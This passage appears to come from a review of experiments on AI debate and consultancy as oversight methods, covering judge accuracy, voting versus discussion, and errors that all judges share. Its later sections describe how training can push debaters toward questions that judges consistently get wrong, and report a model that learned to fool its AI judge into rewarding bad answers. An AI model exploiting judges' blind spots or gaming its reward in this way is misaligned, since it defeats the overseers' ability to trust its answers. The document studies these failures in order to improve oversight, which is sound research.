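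In the paper's own experiment, judges never saw the science-fiction stories under debate, which averaged about 27,700 characters. The debaters had read the story and could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. The judge questioned them after each round, decided when to stop, and chose between two answers.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Judges earned an hourly wage that didn't depend on their results, but a leaderboard ranked them by score. A judge's score for each debate was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who was 95% sure of an answer lost 0.07 points if it was right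 and 4.3 if it was wrong.

Judges were instructed to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. They saw the right answer after every debate, and the group met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong. Unlike the 2019 debate rules, the instructions didn't require judges to punish lies, but judges usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious lie, so they seem to have developed some common standards through practice.

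Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

Accuracy varied between judges. The top two made no mistakes in 36 human debates, while the other judges were right about 80% of the time. Luck may have helped the top two, since someone who is right 84% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, and these were the best two of up to 19 people.

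Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between judges. Its estimates imply roughly these accuracies for a typical judge and for judges one standard deviation below and above him:

| | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between AI systems | 60% | 79% | 90% |
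| Consultancy with an AI system | 52% | 86% | 97% |

With an AI consultant, a weaker judge would do little better than guessing, while a stronger judge would rarely be wrong. The last row is especially uncertain because it is based on only 76 sessions.

Some questions were debated more than once, with a different judge each time. The variances that Michael and colleagues report imply that two judges of the same question gave different answers about 30% of the time in human debates. Judges with an accuracy of 84% would differ about 26% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, so the mistakes don't seem to have been concentrated on the same few questions. The 30% doesn't measure how often judges would disagree about the same debate, because one pair of debaters may have found a quotation that the other pair missed.

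### What the judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict. Several errors could contribute to one verdict, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Error | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
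| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing his mind | 8% | 4% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |

The percentages are based on 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so 38% of the wrongly judged debates is nine. Missing an argument is a plausible source of random error, because a judge may miss it one day and notice it another. Other judges are more likely to share a false intuition.

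A rule could remove the inconsistency caused by judges stopping too early. Two judges who start with the same arguments but stop after different rounds decide on different evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. The scoring already gave judges some reason to continue. For a judge who was 90% sure, becoming just two percentage points surer made up for the scoring penalty of another round. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped anyway because another round took time and effort.

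Michael and colleagues would give calibration training and continuous feedback to skilled judges who aren't experts in the subject, then use those judges' verdicts to train an AI judge. People would keep checking the AI judge as the debaters improved. Michael and colleagues note that feedback may not be available once a debate system is in use.

### Choosing judges who agree

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but had AI systems do all the arguing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system used the one that GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. Every debate lasted three rounds, so judges couldn't stop too early. Judges were equally accurate in debates whether they read a finished transcript or could ask questions between rounds.

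Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral. They required fluent English and strong general reasoning, and paid $35 an hour, including for training. In the first week, recruits judged 24 sessions about easier texts and saw the right answer after each. In the second week, they judged 24 sessions about harder stories without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues then dropped the quarter of recruits who agreed least with the group's consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they considered poor, which left 21 judges.

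They could have ranked recruits by accuracy, since they had the answers. They chose not to because a real oversight project would have no answers to its hardest questions. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, the consensus is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, the judge agrees with the consensus when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

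| Accuracy of the consensus | Agreement of a judge who is right 90% of the time | Agreement of a judge who is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 46% |

Ranking people by how often they agree with the consensus finds the accurate ones if the consensus is nearly always right. If it is right half the time, agreement doesn't indicate accuracy. If it is usually wrong, for example because most recruits share a false belief, the project drops its better judges first. Khan and colleagues checked afterwards and found that agreement and accuracy ranked their recruits very similarly, so their filter mostly picked accurate people. A project without known correct answers couldn't make that check.

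Luck may have affected which recruits stayed. Half of each recruit's 24 sessions in the second week were consultancies, and the software randomly chose which side each consultant argued for. A recruit who got several extra dishonest consultants would probably have disagreed with the consensus more often.

The 21 who remained then spent five weeks judging seven more batches of questions in trial versions of the experiment. They also played a calibration game for an hour or two, because the first attempt to teach them calibration had failed. During training, Khan and colleagues had shown recruits a score based on a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. Many recruits misunderstood the rule and thought the best strategy was to claim maximum confidence every time.

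### 161 wrong verdicts

In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks, with no feedback. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The judges gave 161 wrong verdicts. Most of those in debates were due more to the debaters than to the judges. In 67% of the debates judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and had relied on a false intuition in only 5%, compared with 29% in the earlier experiment at New York University. In 4%, the judge had chosen the wrong answer by accident, and his explanation supported the right one.

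Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies. The wider spread in consultancies came from sessions with a dishonest consultant, in which some judges were much more accurate than others. When the consultant was honest, the spread was similar to that in debates.

Chance would produce some of this difference. Each judge had about 23 debates and 23 consultancies. Even if all 21 judges had been equally skilled, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in debates and 9 in consultancies. Chance has more effect in consultancies because accuracy there is closer to 50%. Khan and colleagues don't report how much of the spread remains after accounting for chance.

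Four to eight judges answered each question under each version of the protocol, but the software generated a new transcript every time, so judges who disagreed had read different arguments. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of six judges with independent errors would be right about 99% of the time, so the judges seem to have shared only a few mistakes. But new transcripts also gave the honest debater several attempts at finding a good quotation, and Khan and colleagues say they don't know whether combining verdicts mainly removed the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

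Because of how the judges were selected, these results are limited evidence about how other people would do. Removing recruits who disagreed with the rest makes the remaining group look more consistent under any protocol. This doesn't explain why the same 21 people did better in debates than in consultancies, but nobody knows how the nine who left would have done. They might have gained more from debate because they needed more help, or less because they couldn't follow it. An oversight project that hired people without this filter, or gave them less practice, shouldn't expect 88%.

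### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges usually have no prior opinion about questions on a fictional story, which removes one reason for them to differ. In 91% of the New York University debates, judges initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. People who judge questions about the real world often start with an opinion.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They selected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Judges decided whether the claims were true or false. GPT-4o argued for one side or both over three rounds, and judges could ask questions.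 Each judge gave a verdict and a level of confidence before and after the three rounds.

Rahman and colleagues removed poor-quality work and analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each. Their averages for sessions per person imply that about 68 people completed consultancies and about 51 completed debates, so the two groups of judges weren't quite the same.

| Share of verdicts that were right | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
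|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 64% | 62% |
| After debate | 71% | 69% |
| Before consultancy | 63% | 59% |
| After consultancy, all sessions | 56% | 64% |
| After consultancy with an honest adviser | 86% | 82% |
| After consultancy with a dishonest adviser | 29% | 47% |

Before hearing any arguments, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A person's general views on COVID-19 did little to predict how well they would judge a specific claim. Both groups improved by about seven points with debate and remained two points apart.

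In consultancy, mainstream judges followed the adviser more often than sceptics did, whichever answer it argued for. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, 39.5% of mainstream judges still held that answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. People who distrust official advice may also be harder for an AI system to persuade, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

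Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, which together account for most of the gap. Among sceptics, the advantage for debate was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the two groups, but the evidence is weak because, in their statistical model, the difference in how belief affected accuracy under the two protocols could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

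Consultancy itself makes judges inconsistent, because their accuracy depends heavily on whether the adviser is honest. Across both groups, judges were right 84% of the time with an honest adviser and 37% with a dishonest one. If these rates applied to every claim, two judges with opposing advisers would agree about 41% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. Two judges who both had dishonest advisers would agree 53% of the time, mostly on the wrong answer. By the same calculation, two judges in separate debates would agree 58% of the time.

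Judges were also less overconfident after debate than after consultancy, though they were overconfident under both protocols, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. Their final Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

Rahman and colleagues report agreement rates only between people and AI judges. In debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge 68% of the time. Each was right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed about 58% of the time if their errors were independent. People and the model probably tended to make mistakes on some of the same claims.

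### Protocol or people?

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19, mostly student debaters | 21 of 30 recruits | 68 of 650 candidates |
| Main criterion for choosing them | Experience of debating | Agreement and written explanations | Beliefs about COVID-19 |
| Subject | Stories | Stories | Claims about COVID-19 |
| Debaters | People | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
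| Right after debate | 84% | 88% | 70% |
| Right after consultancy | 74% | 78% | 60% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy is about ten points in every column, and most of it probably comes from the protocol. The best evidence is from the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where every judge did about as many debates as consultancies and the software rotated the questions between them. Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates, and some participants had changed by then. The advantage was still statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between judges, but barely (p = 0.049). Debate had no advantage with GPT-4 as debater, so the protocol's effect also depends on the debater.

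The protocol probably also explains part of the smaller spread between judges in debates, since every judge hears both sides. In consultancy, each judge hears only one side, chosen at random. A company could remove that source of disagreement by giving all its judges the same consultant, but if the consultant was wrong, most of the judges might be wrong too.

By contrast, the columns can't explain why judges were right in 88% of debates about stories and 70% of those about COVID-19. The COVID-19 judges had existing opinions, but they also judged different material, faced a different model, and hadn't had the same selection and practice. The differences in confidence are just as hard to explain. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, while the student debaters were overconfident when nearly certain. The calibration game may have helped, but it had no control group, and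 the judges who played it couldn't enter a confidence above 95% in the final test.

The experiments with stories also reveal little about whether people read a question the same way, because the researchers tried to exclude questions that people might read differently. Real users' questions aren't filtered this way. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every person who had read the story without a time limit called it unambiguous. Michael and colleagues required all such readers to have chosen the official answer. Even so, their debaters afterwards rated the official answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and as more likely wrong than right another 3%.

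Measuring agreement between judges wouldn't necessarily take more work. Khan and colleagues collected about 240 verdicts on finished debate transcripts, with one judge reading each transcript. If they had generated one transcript for each of the 47 questions, five judges could have read each one, for a total of 235 verdicts, and the researchers would have learned how often people disagree about the same debate. But one bad argument from the honest debater could then have misled all five judges. With two transcripts per question and two or three judges per transcript, researchers could compare disagreement about the same debate with differences between debates on the same question.

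Khan and colleagues never asked a judge the same question twice, because people remember questions, so their experiment can't show whether a judge would agree with himself. Researchers could test this by showing some transcripts to the same judge again a few months later. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each participant saw only one debate, so a wrong verdict could mean a poor judge or a hard debate.

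## When judges disagree, is it better to vote or to discuss?

When several people judge the same debate or answer the same sub-question, some will disagree, and researchers have to combine their verdicts into one. The researchers can count votes, ask the judges to talk it over, or let someone senior decide. The best method depends on why the judges disagree.

### Three reasons for a split verdict

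Three people answer whether Hugh's passport will be ready before he leaves, and two say yes and one says no. The person who said no may have carelessly read "three weeks" as "three days". Asking again or asking more people will usually fix that, because few others will make the same mistake.

The question may also be ambiguous, since "ready" could mean printed or delivered. More votes would show which reading is more popular, but not which one Hugh meant. Rewriting the question or adding the missing context would fix this.

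Judges who read the question the same way may still trust different evidence, such as the passport office's published times or recent complaints from applicants. They may also differ in their values, such as whether they accept a one-in-ten chance of missing the flight. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a position paper on data labelling, discusses approaches that treat such disagreement as information worth keeping. A project that needs a single answer can let someone with authority choose it and still record who dissented and why.

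Ann's comparison of Bali and Alaska shows how little voting helps with ambiguity. Suppose 60% of workers assume one traveller and 40% assume two. If one worker prices each destination, the two prices rest on different assumptions 48% of the time. If three workers price each destination and the majority's assumption is used, the prices still rest on different assumptions 46% of the time.

### Telling ambiguity from disagreement

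A vote count looks the same whether the judges were unsure or firmly opposed. To separate the two, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked people for the range of ratings they would accept instead of a single rating. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. For disagreement, they take the share of one person's range that overlaps with another's, subtract the overlap expected by chance, and reverse the sign. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap expected by chance is simply the width of the other person's range. With two judges, the measures work like this:

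| First judge's range | Second judge's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Discuss, then write a guideline |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | Add context |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | None needed |

Chen and Zhang had crowd workers rate the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments by Wikipedia editors. For context, they supplied a sentence using each word, or the comment the editor was replying to. To reduce disagreement, they had other workers discuss their differing ratings and propose guidelines, then gave those guidelines to new raters.

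Context reduced ambiguity by 21% for the most ambiguous tenth of the word pairs and 26% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for the word pairs with the most disagreement and 11% for the comments with the most disagreement, again taking the top tenth of each set. Each tenth was only five items, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when measured again. But using guidelines for the ambiguous items, or context for those with the most disagreement, produced no significant reduction, so matching the remedy to the problem probably mattered.

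Applying one remedy to every item worked less well. Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity but slightly raised average disagreement, and adding guidelines to every item slightly raised both, though these increases could be due to chance. On the most disputed word pairs, guidelines reduced disagreement but made people less sure of their own ratings. Chen and Zhang suspect that new rules, such as counting opposites like light and dark as similar, gave people more factors to consider.

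They also simulated giving only the worst items the remedy that suited them. Items that scored high on both ambiguity and disagreement received context first, because earlier research had found that discussion can fail when people lack context. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly, partly because at least 80% of the items received no remedy.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let people say that a disagreement couldn't be settled. Workers first classified texts alone. One task was to spot sarcasm, which is partly subjective, and the other was to decide whether a text expressed a particular relation, which had an objective answer. The researchers then formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter, so a vote would have settled every case two to one. Instead, the workers discussed each case in writing over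 two rounds and could highlight evidence in the text. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

Schaekermann and colleagues found that whether a group settled a case depended on how much its members initially disagreed and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it. They also found support for earlier evidence that discussion can make answers more accurate. The researchers gave extra paid classification work to workers who had few cases to discuss, so that nobody would gain by agreeing just to finish early.

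### What voting can and can't fix

If three judges are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Accuracy of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

In the tree of fifteen steps, taking the majority vote of three judges at every step would raise the chance of a right final answer from 46% to 90%, but it would take 45 judgements instead of 15. Asking a third judge only when the first two disagree, which happens at 9.5% of steps, would give the same result with about 31 judgements on average, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree.

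If the three judges always make the same errors, the figure stays at 46% when they vote. Even a few shared errors substantially reduce the gain from voting. Suppose each judge is still right 95% of the time, but one question in 100 misleads all of them, and their other errors are independent. A majority of three then gets the whole tree right 80% of the time instead of 90%. Adding more judges could not raise this above 86%, which is the chance that none of the fifteen steps is misleading (0.99¹⁵).

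When judges are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. At 40% accuracy, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 15% of the time. Accuracy could fall that low on a point that a dishonest debater has picked, even if the judges are right 95% of the time on ordinary points. This matters for proposals to use juries to defend against debaters who exploit judges' weaknesses.

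### An experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested voting and discussion after debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they believed people had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to get roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs.

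Participants then chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. According to the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. According to the false one, it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Afterwards, most participants read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

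The experiment had five conditions, with 80 to 127 people in each. In one, people had a consultancy. In another, they read a debate, and in a third, they read a debate but then answered a question about a related subtopic. In the other two, people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it in a chat room, either with a few other people or with two AI models.

| Share of verdicts that were right | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
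|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). In the debate condition, 19 of the 92 participants changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Part of the gain reflects that group's unusually low starting point. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

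Carro and colleagues simulated voting by forming 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate and combining the verdicts they had given before any discussion. Debate accounts for most of the 19-point gain. Across the three conditions that supplied these verdicts, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so voting added about four points, roughly what the formula predicts for independent errors. Voting also lowered the starting figure, because individuals were right slightly less than half the time before the debate, and a majority vote makes such a group less accurate. The comparison is rough because the artificial groups included only 216 of the 324 people in those conditions.

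Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, but it was right in only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority vote. The members' earlier beliefs made a much larger difference. Groups in which most people had started with the right general belief were right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 42% for the other groups.

Discussion among people didn't help. A coordinator kept the conversation going for three to ten minutes, after which six of the 127 participants had switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Discussion with the AI models produced a small gain that could be due to chance. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, workers could point to evidence in the text they were classifying. The debate judges had only the arguments they had all just read, so perhaps they had little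 left to tell each other.

Judges' confidence before the discussion was more informative. Among people who had read a debate on the subtopic they were asked about, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. A project could ask for extra votes when confidence is low. It should collect the ratings before the judges talk, since discussion may raise confidence for no good reason.

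These results come from one fairly simple kind of task, where the right answer was a fact that someone could look up. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

### Agreement without accuracy

Discussion improves accuracy when someone has a fact or argument that the others lack and can recognise as right. If one judge knows that delivery adds eight days, she can correct two colleagues who would have outvoted her. But people also give way because they are outnumbered, want to be polite, or want to finish.

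Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. All three agree at the start in 28% of cases. If the dissenter joins the majority whenever they split, they end up agreeing in every case but are right only 65% of the time, the same as if they had voted. The project also loses useful information, because unanimous verdicts were right 77% of the time before the discussion and majority verdicts in split cases only 60%, but afterwards all the verdicts look equally certain.

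Requiring consensus increases the pressure to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues cite jury research which found that jurors changed their minds more often, and were more confident in the verdict, when it had to be unanimous.

Carro and colleagues found strong conformity in panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed some copies to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. During discussion, copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%.

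Requiring panels to reach consensus reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels where most copies had been told to hold the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. About 4% of panels failed to agree, and Carro and colleagues counted these as wrong, which may explain much of the overall drop. Voting among copies of the same model brought no significant gain, and neither did using seven judges instead of three.

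Discussion helped mixed panels, which Carro and colleagues built by drawing judges from five models and giving them varied demographic profiles. It raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. The experiment varied the models and the profiles together, so it can't show which helped. Judges in mixed panels were also the least likely to adopt a false belief when instructed to, so some may have already known the right answer before the discussion.

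Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared a classifier called Jev with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 5,000 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time.

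The AI judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven sets of texts that used graded scales. For essays by language learners, weighted kappa averaged 0.38 between two AI judges and 0.18 between an AI judge and the human label. Agreement between a human rater and the other human raters was 0.50. The AI judges mostly gave lower marks than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, so part of the gap could come from different standards rather than mistakes.

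Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, give an example from a competition in which AI systems argued against a simulated user. The user said that the Earth was not flat, and the system agreed and offered further evidence. The official annotators failed this reply on all four criteria because the system had argued for the same side as the user. All six language models used as judges passed it on all four.

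Judges from the same company gave especially similar scores. The average correlation was 0.84 between two Claude models and 0.77 between two GPT models. Two accurate judges would also give similar scores, so these figures alone don't prove that the judges shared errors. But Miyaguchi and Johnston found that the models' consensus didn't reliably match the official assessments.

### When a senior judge helps

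A project can also send disagreements to a senior judge. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. They agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4%, and split in the remaining 32%. The final accuracy then depends on who settles the splits:

| Who settles the splits | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| A coin | 80% |
| A third judge who is right about 80% of them | 90% |
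| A senior judge who is right about 95% of them | 94% |
| Someone who is always right | 96% |

A senior judge with an excellent overall record may still do little better than an ordinary third judge on disputed cases, because these are usually harder than average. Nobody reviews the 4% of cases in which the first two judges make the same mistake. The more often their errors coincide, the fewer mistakes reach the senior judge.

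Rao and Callison-Burch tested a similar arrangement with AI judges, in which Jev passed its least certain verdicts to a language model. Even when they chose the cutoff with hindsight, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. An appeal helps only if the second judge corrects the first judge's errors, and more expensive language models didn't help much either because they repeated the same errors.

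A project without known answers may struggle to identify such a person. *On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment* (Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov, 2015) describes a game at the search company Yandex in which pairs of people judged how relevant web pages were to a search, first separately and then together. If they still disagreed, a referee heard both sides and decided. After the first round, the organisers gave this role to the available participant who had agreed most often with their partners before discussion.

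Megorskaya and colleagues concluded that agreement can substitute for accuracy in some circumstances. But if most participants share a false belief, using agreement this way favours a referee who shares it. The researchers also expected that people rewarded only for agreeing might give every page the same rating, and they designed one version of the game to test this.

A senior judge is most useful when they have something the others lack, such as a document, specialist knowledge, or the right to say what the question means. Hugh can tell Ann that his daughter is coming, which the workers could not establish by voting. He can also decide whether a one-in-ten chance of missing the flight is acceptable, since he would bear the consequences.

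The choice between two transit plans affects a whole city, so no single person can settle it in the same way. An official may have the authority to choose, but the training data should still show that the judges were divided. Otherwise, an AI system trained on the official's decision could learn that one plan was clearly better, when the judges had only disagreed about how much cost a shorter journey justified.

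## What if all the judges share the same error?

When judges disagree on a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also be wrong when they all agree. Suppose every judge wrongly believes that the passport office's "two weeks" includes delivery. They all rule that Hugh's passport will arrive in time. Voting, discussion and appeals can't change the verdict, because nobody dissents.

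Whole professions can agree on a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Asking more physicists in 1880 would only have made the case for the aether look stronger.

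### Training finds the weak spots

In debate, judges' verdicts train the debaters. Arguments that win become more common, including those that win because the judges share a mistake. A small shared error can therefore do more harm than it would if judges only answered questions that came up by chance.

Suppose the judges give unanimous answers to a million ordinary questions and are wrong about 10,000 of them, or 1%. At first, a debater arguing for false answers picks her lines of argument at random, so 1% of her debates end on a question that the judges get wrong. She wins those debates and loses the others. If each round of training doubles the odds that she leads a debate to a misjudged question, her record changes quickly:

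| Rounds of training | Debates that end on a misjudged question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 15 | 99.7% |

The judges haven't changed, so a test on ordinary questions after the fifteenth round would still show 99% accuracy and perfect agreement. If their 1% error had been random, steering would not have helped the debater, because the judges would have been right 99% of the time on whichever question she chose.

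This is a worst case, because an honest opponent also influences where a debate goes, and many topics may not lead to any of the 10,000 questions. But the debater doesn't need to know what the judges' mistake is, or intend to exploit it, since training reinforces whatever wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to finding a "bug" in the human judge, and asks whether debate would fail gracefully if judges departed somewhat from an ideal standard. Debate doesn't fail gracefully in this example, because a 1% error rate is enough to decide nearly every debate.

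Bowkis and colleagues expect the same process when people review research by AI systems. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of one kind of mistake and 5% of another. A system starts out making 90 mistakes of the first kind and 10 of the second, and reviewers catch 86 of the 100. Training then discourages the mistakes reviewers catch, until only one of the first kind and all ten of the second remain. Reviewers now catch only one or two of the eleven. About 10 mistakes get past them instead of 14, but the work looks almost flawless. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could make the remaining mistakes even harder to spot.

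Google DeepMind observed something similar with AI judges in the experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning, using another model's verdicts as the reward. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that this training led the model to fool the judge into giving high rewards to bad answers, and that adding a debate opponent reduced the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, its verdicts in debates became much less reliable. Letting the first model reply to the opponent brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. But the correlation between verdicts and right answers still fell during training, about as fast as it had with the stronger judge and a shorter debate.

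People share weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Changing how one side presented its case, without changing the evidence in the story, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers told the debaters which techniques to use, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn them through training. They also kept only debates in which a technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in a typical debate.

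Judges in that experiment were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If judges generally prefer the first speaker, that is a shared error that a project could remove by showing half the judges each order. However, the experiment used only four stories, and each had a fixed speaking order. The side with the true culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may simply have been harder.

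### Deferring to the same adviser

Judges who start with different errors can come to share one if they all rely on the same AI system. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for this in earlier data and in two experiments of their own.

The earlier data came from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought this was partly because participants questioned the model closely. Recchia and colleagues found that on factual exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. It didn't appear for questions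 about long stories, which participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The data don't prove this, because longer conversations may also just be a sign of harder questions. But the strategy could produce the reported gains without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model's answers instead of guessing, they will score 40% + 60% × 65% = 79% without assessing any arguments, which is higher than either the person or the model scores alone.

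Suppose a newer model is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes only on questions the person can't answer. The same strategy scores 95%, no better than the model alone, because the person catches none of the model's mistakes. Everyone else who uses the strategy makes the same mistakes.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could chat with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw arguments it had written for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

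The second experiment was more realistic. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions from the same four fields. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, along with its reasoning, and knew that such answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI, or roughly 16 hours per person in total. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check each answer.

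GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers averaged 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so after 16 hours of checking they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a reason to believe it.

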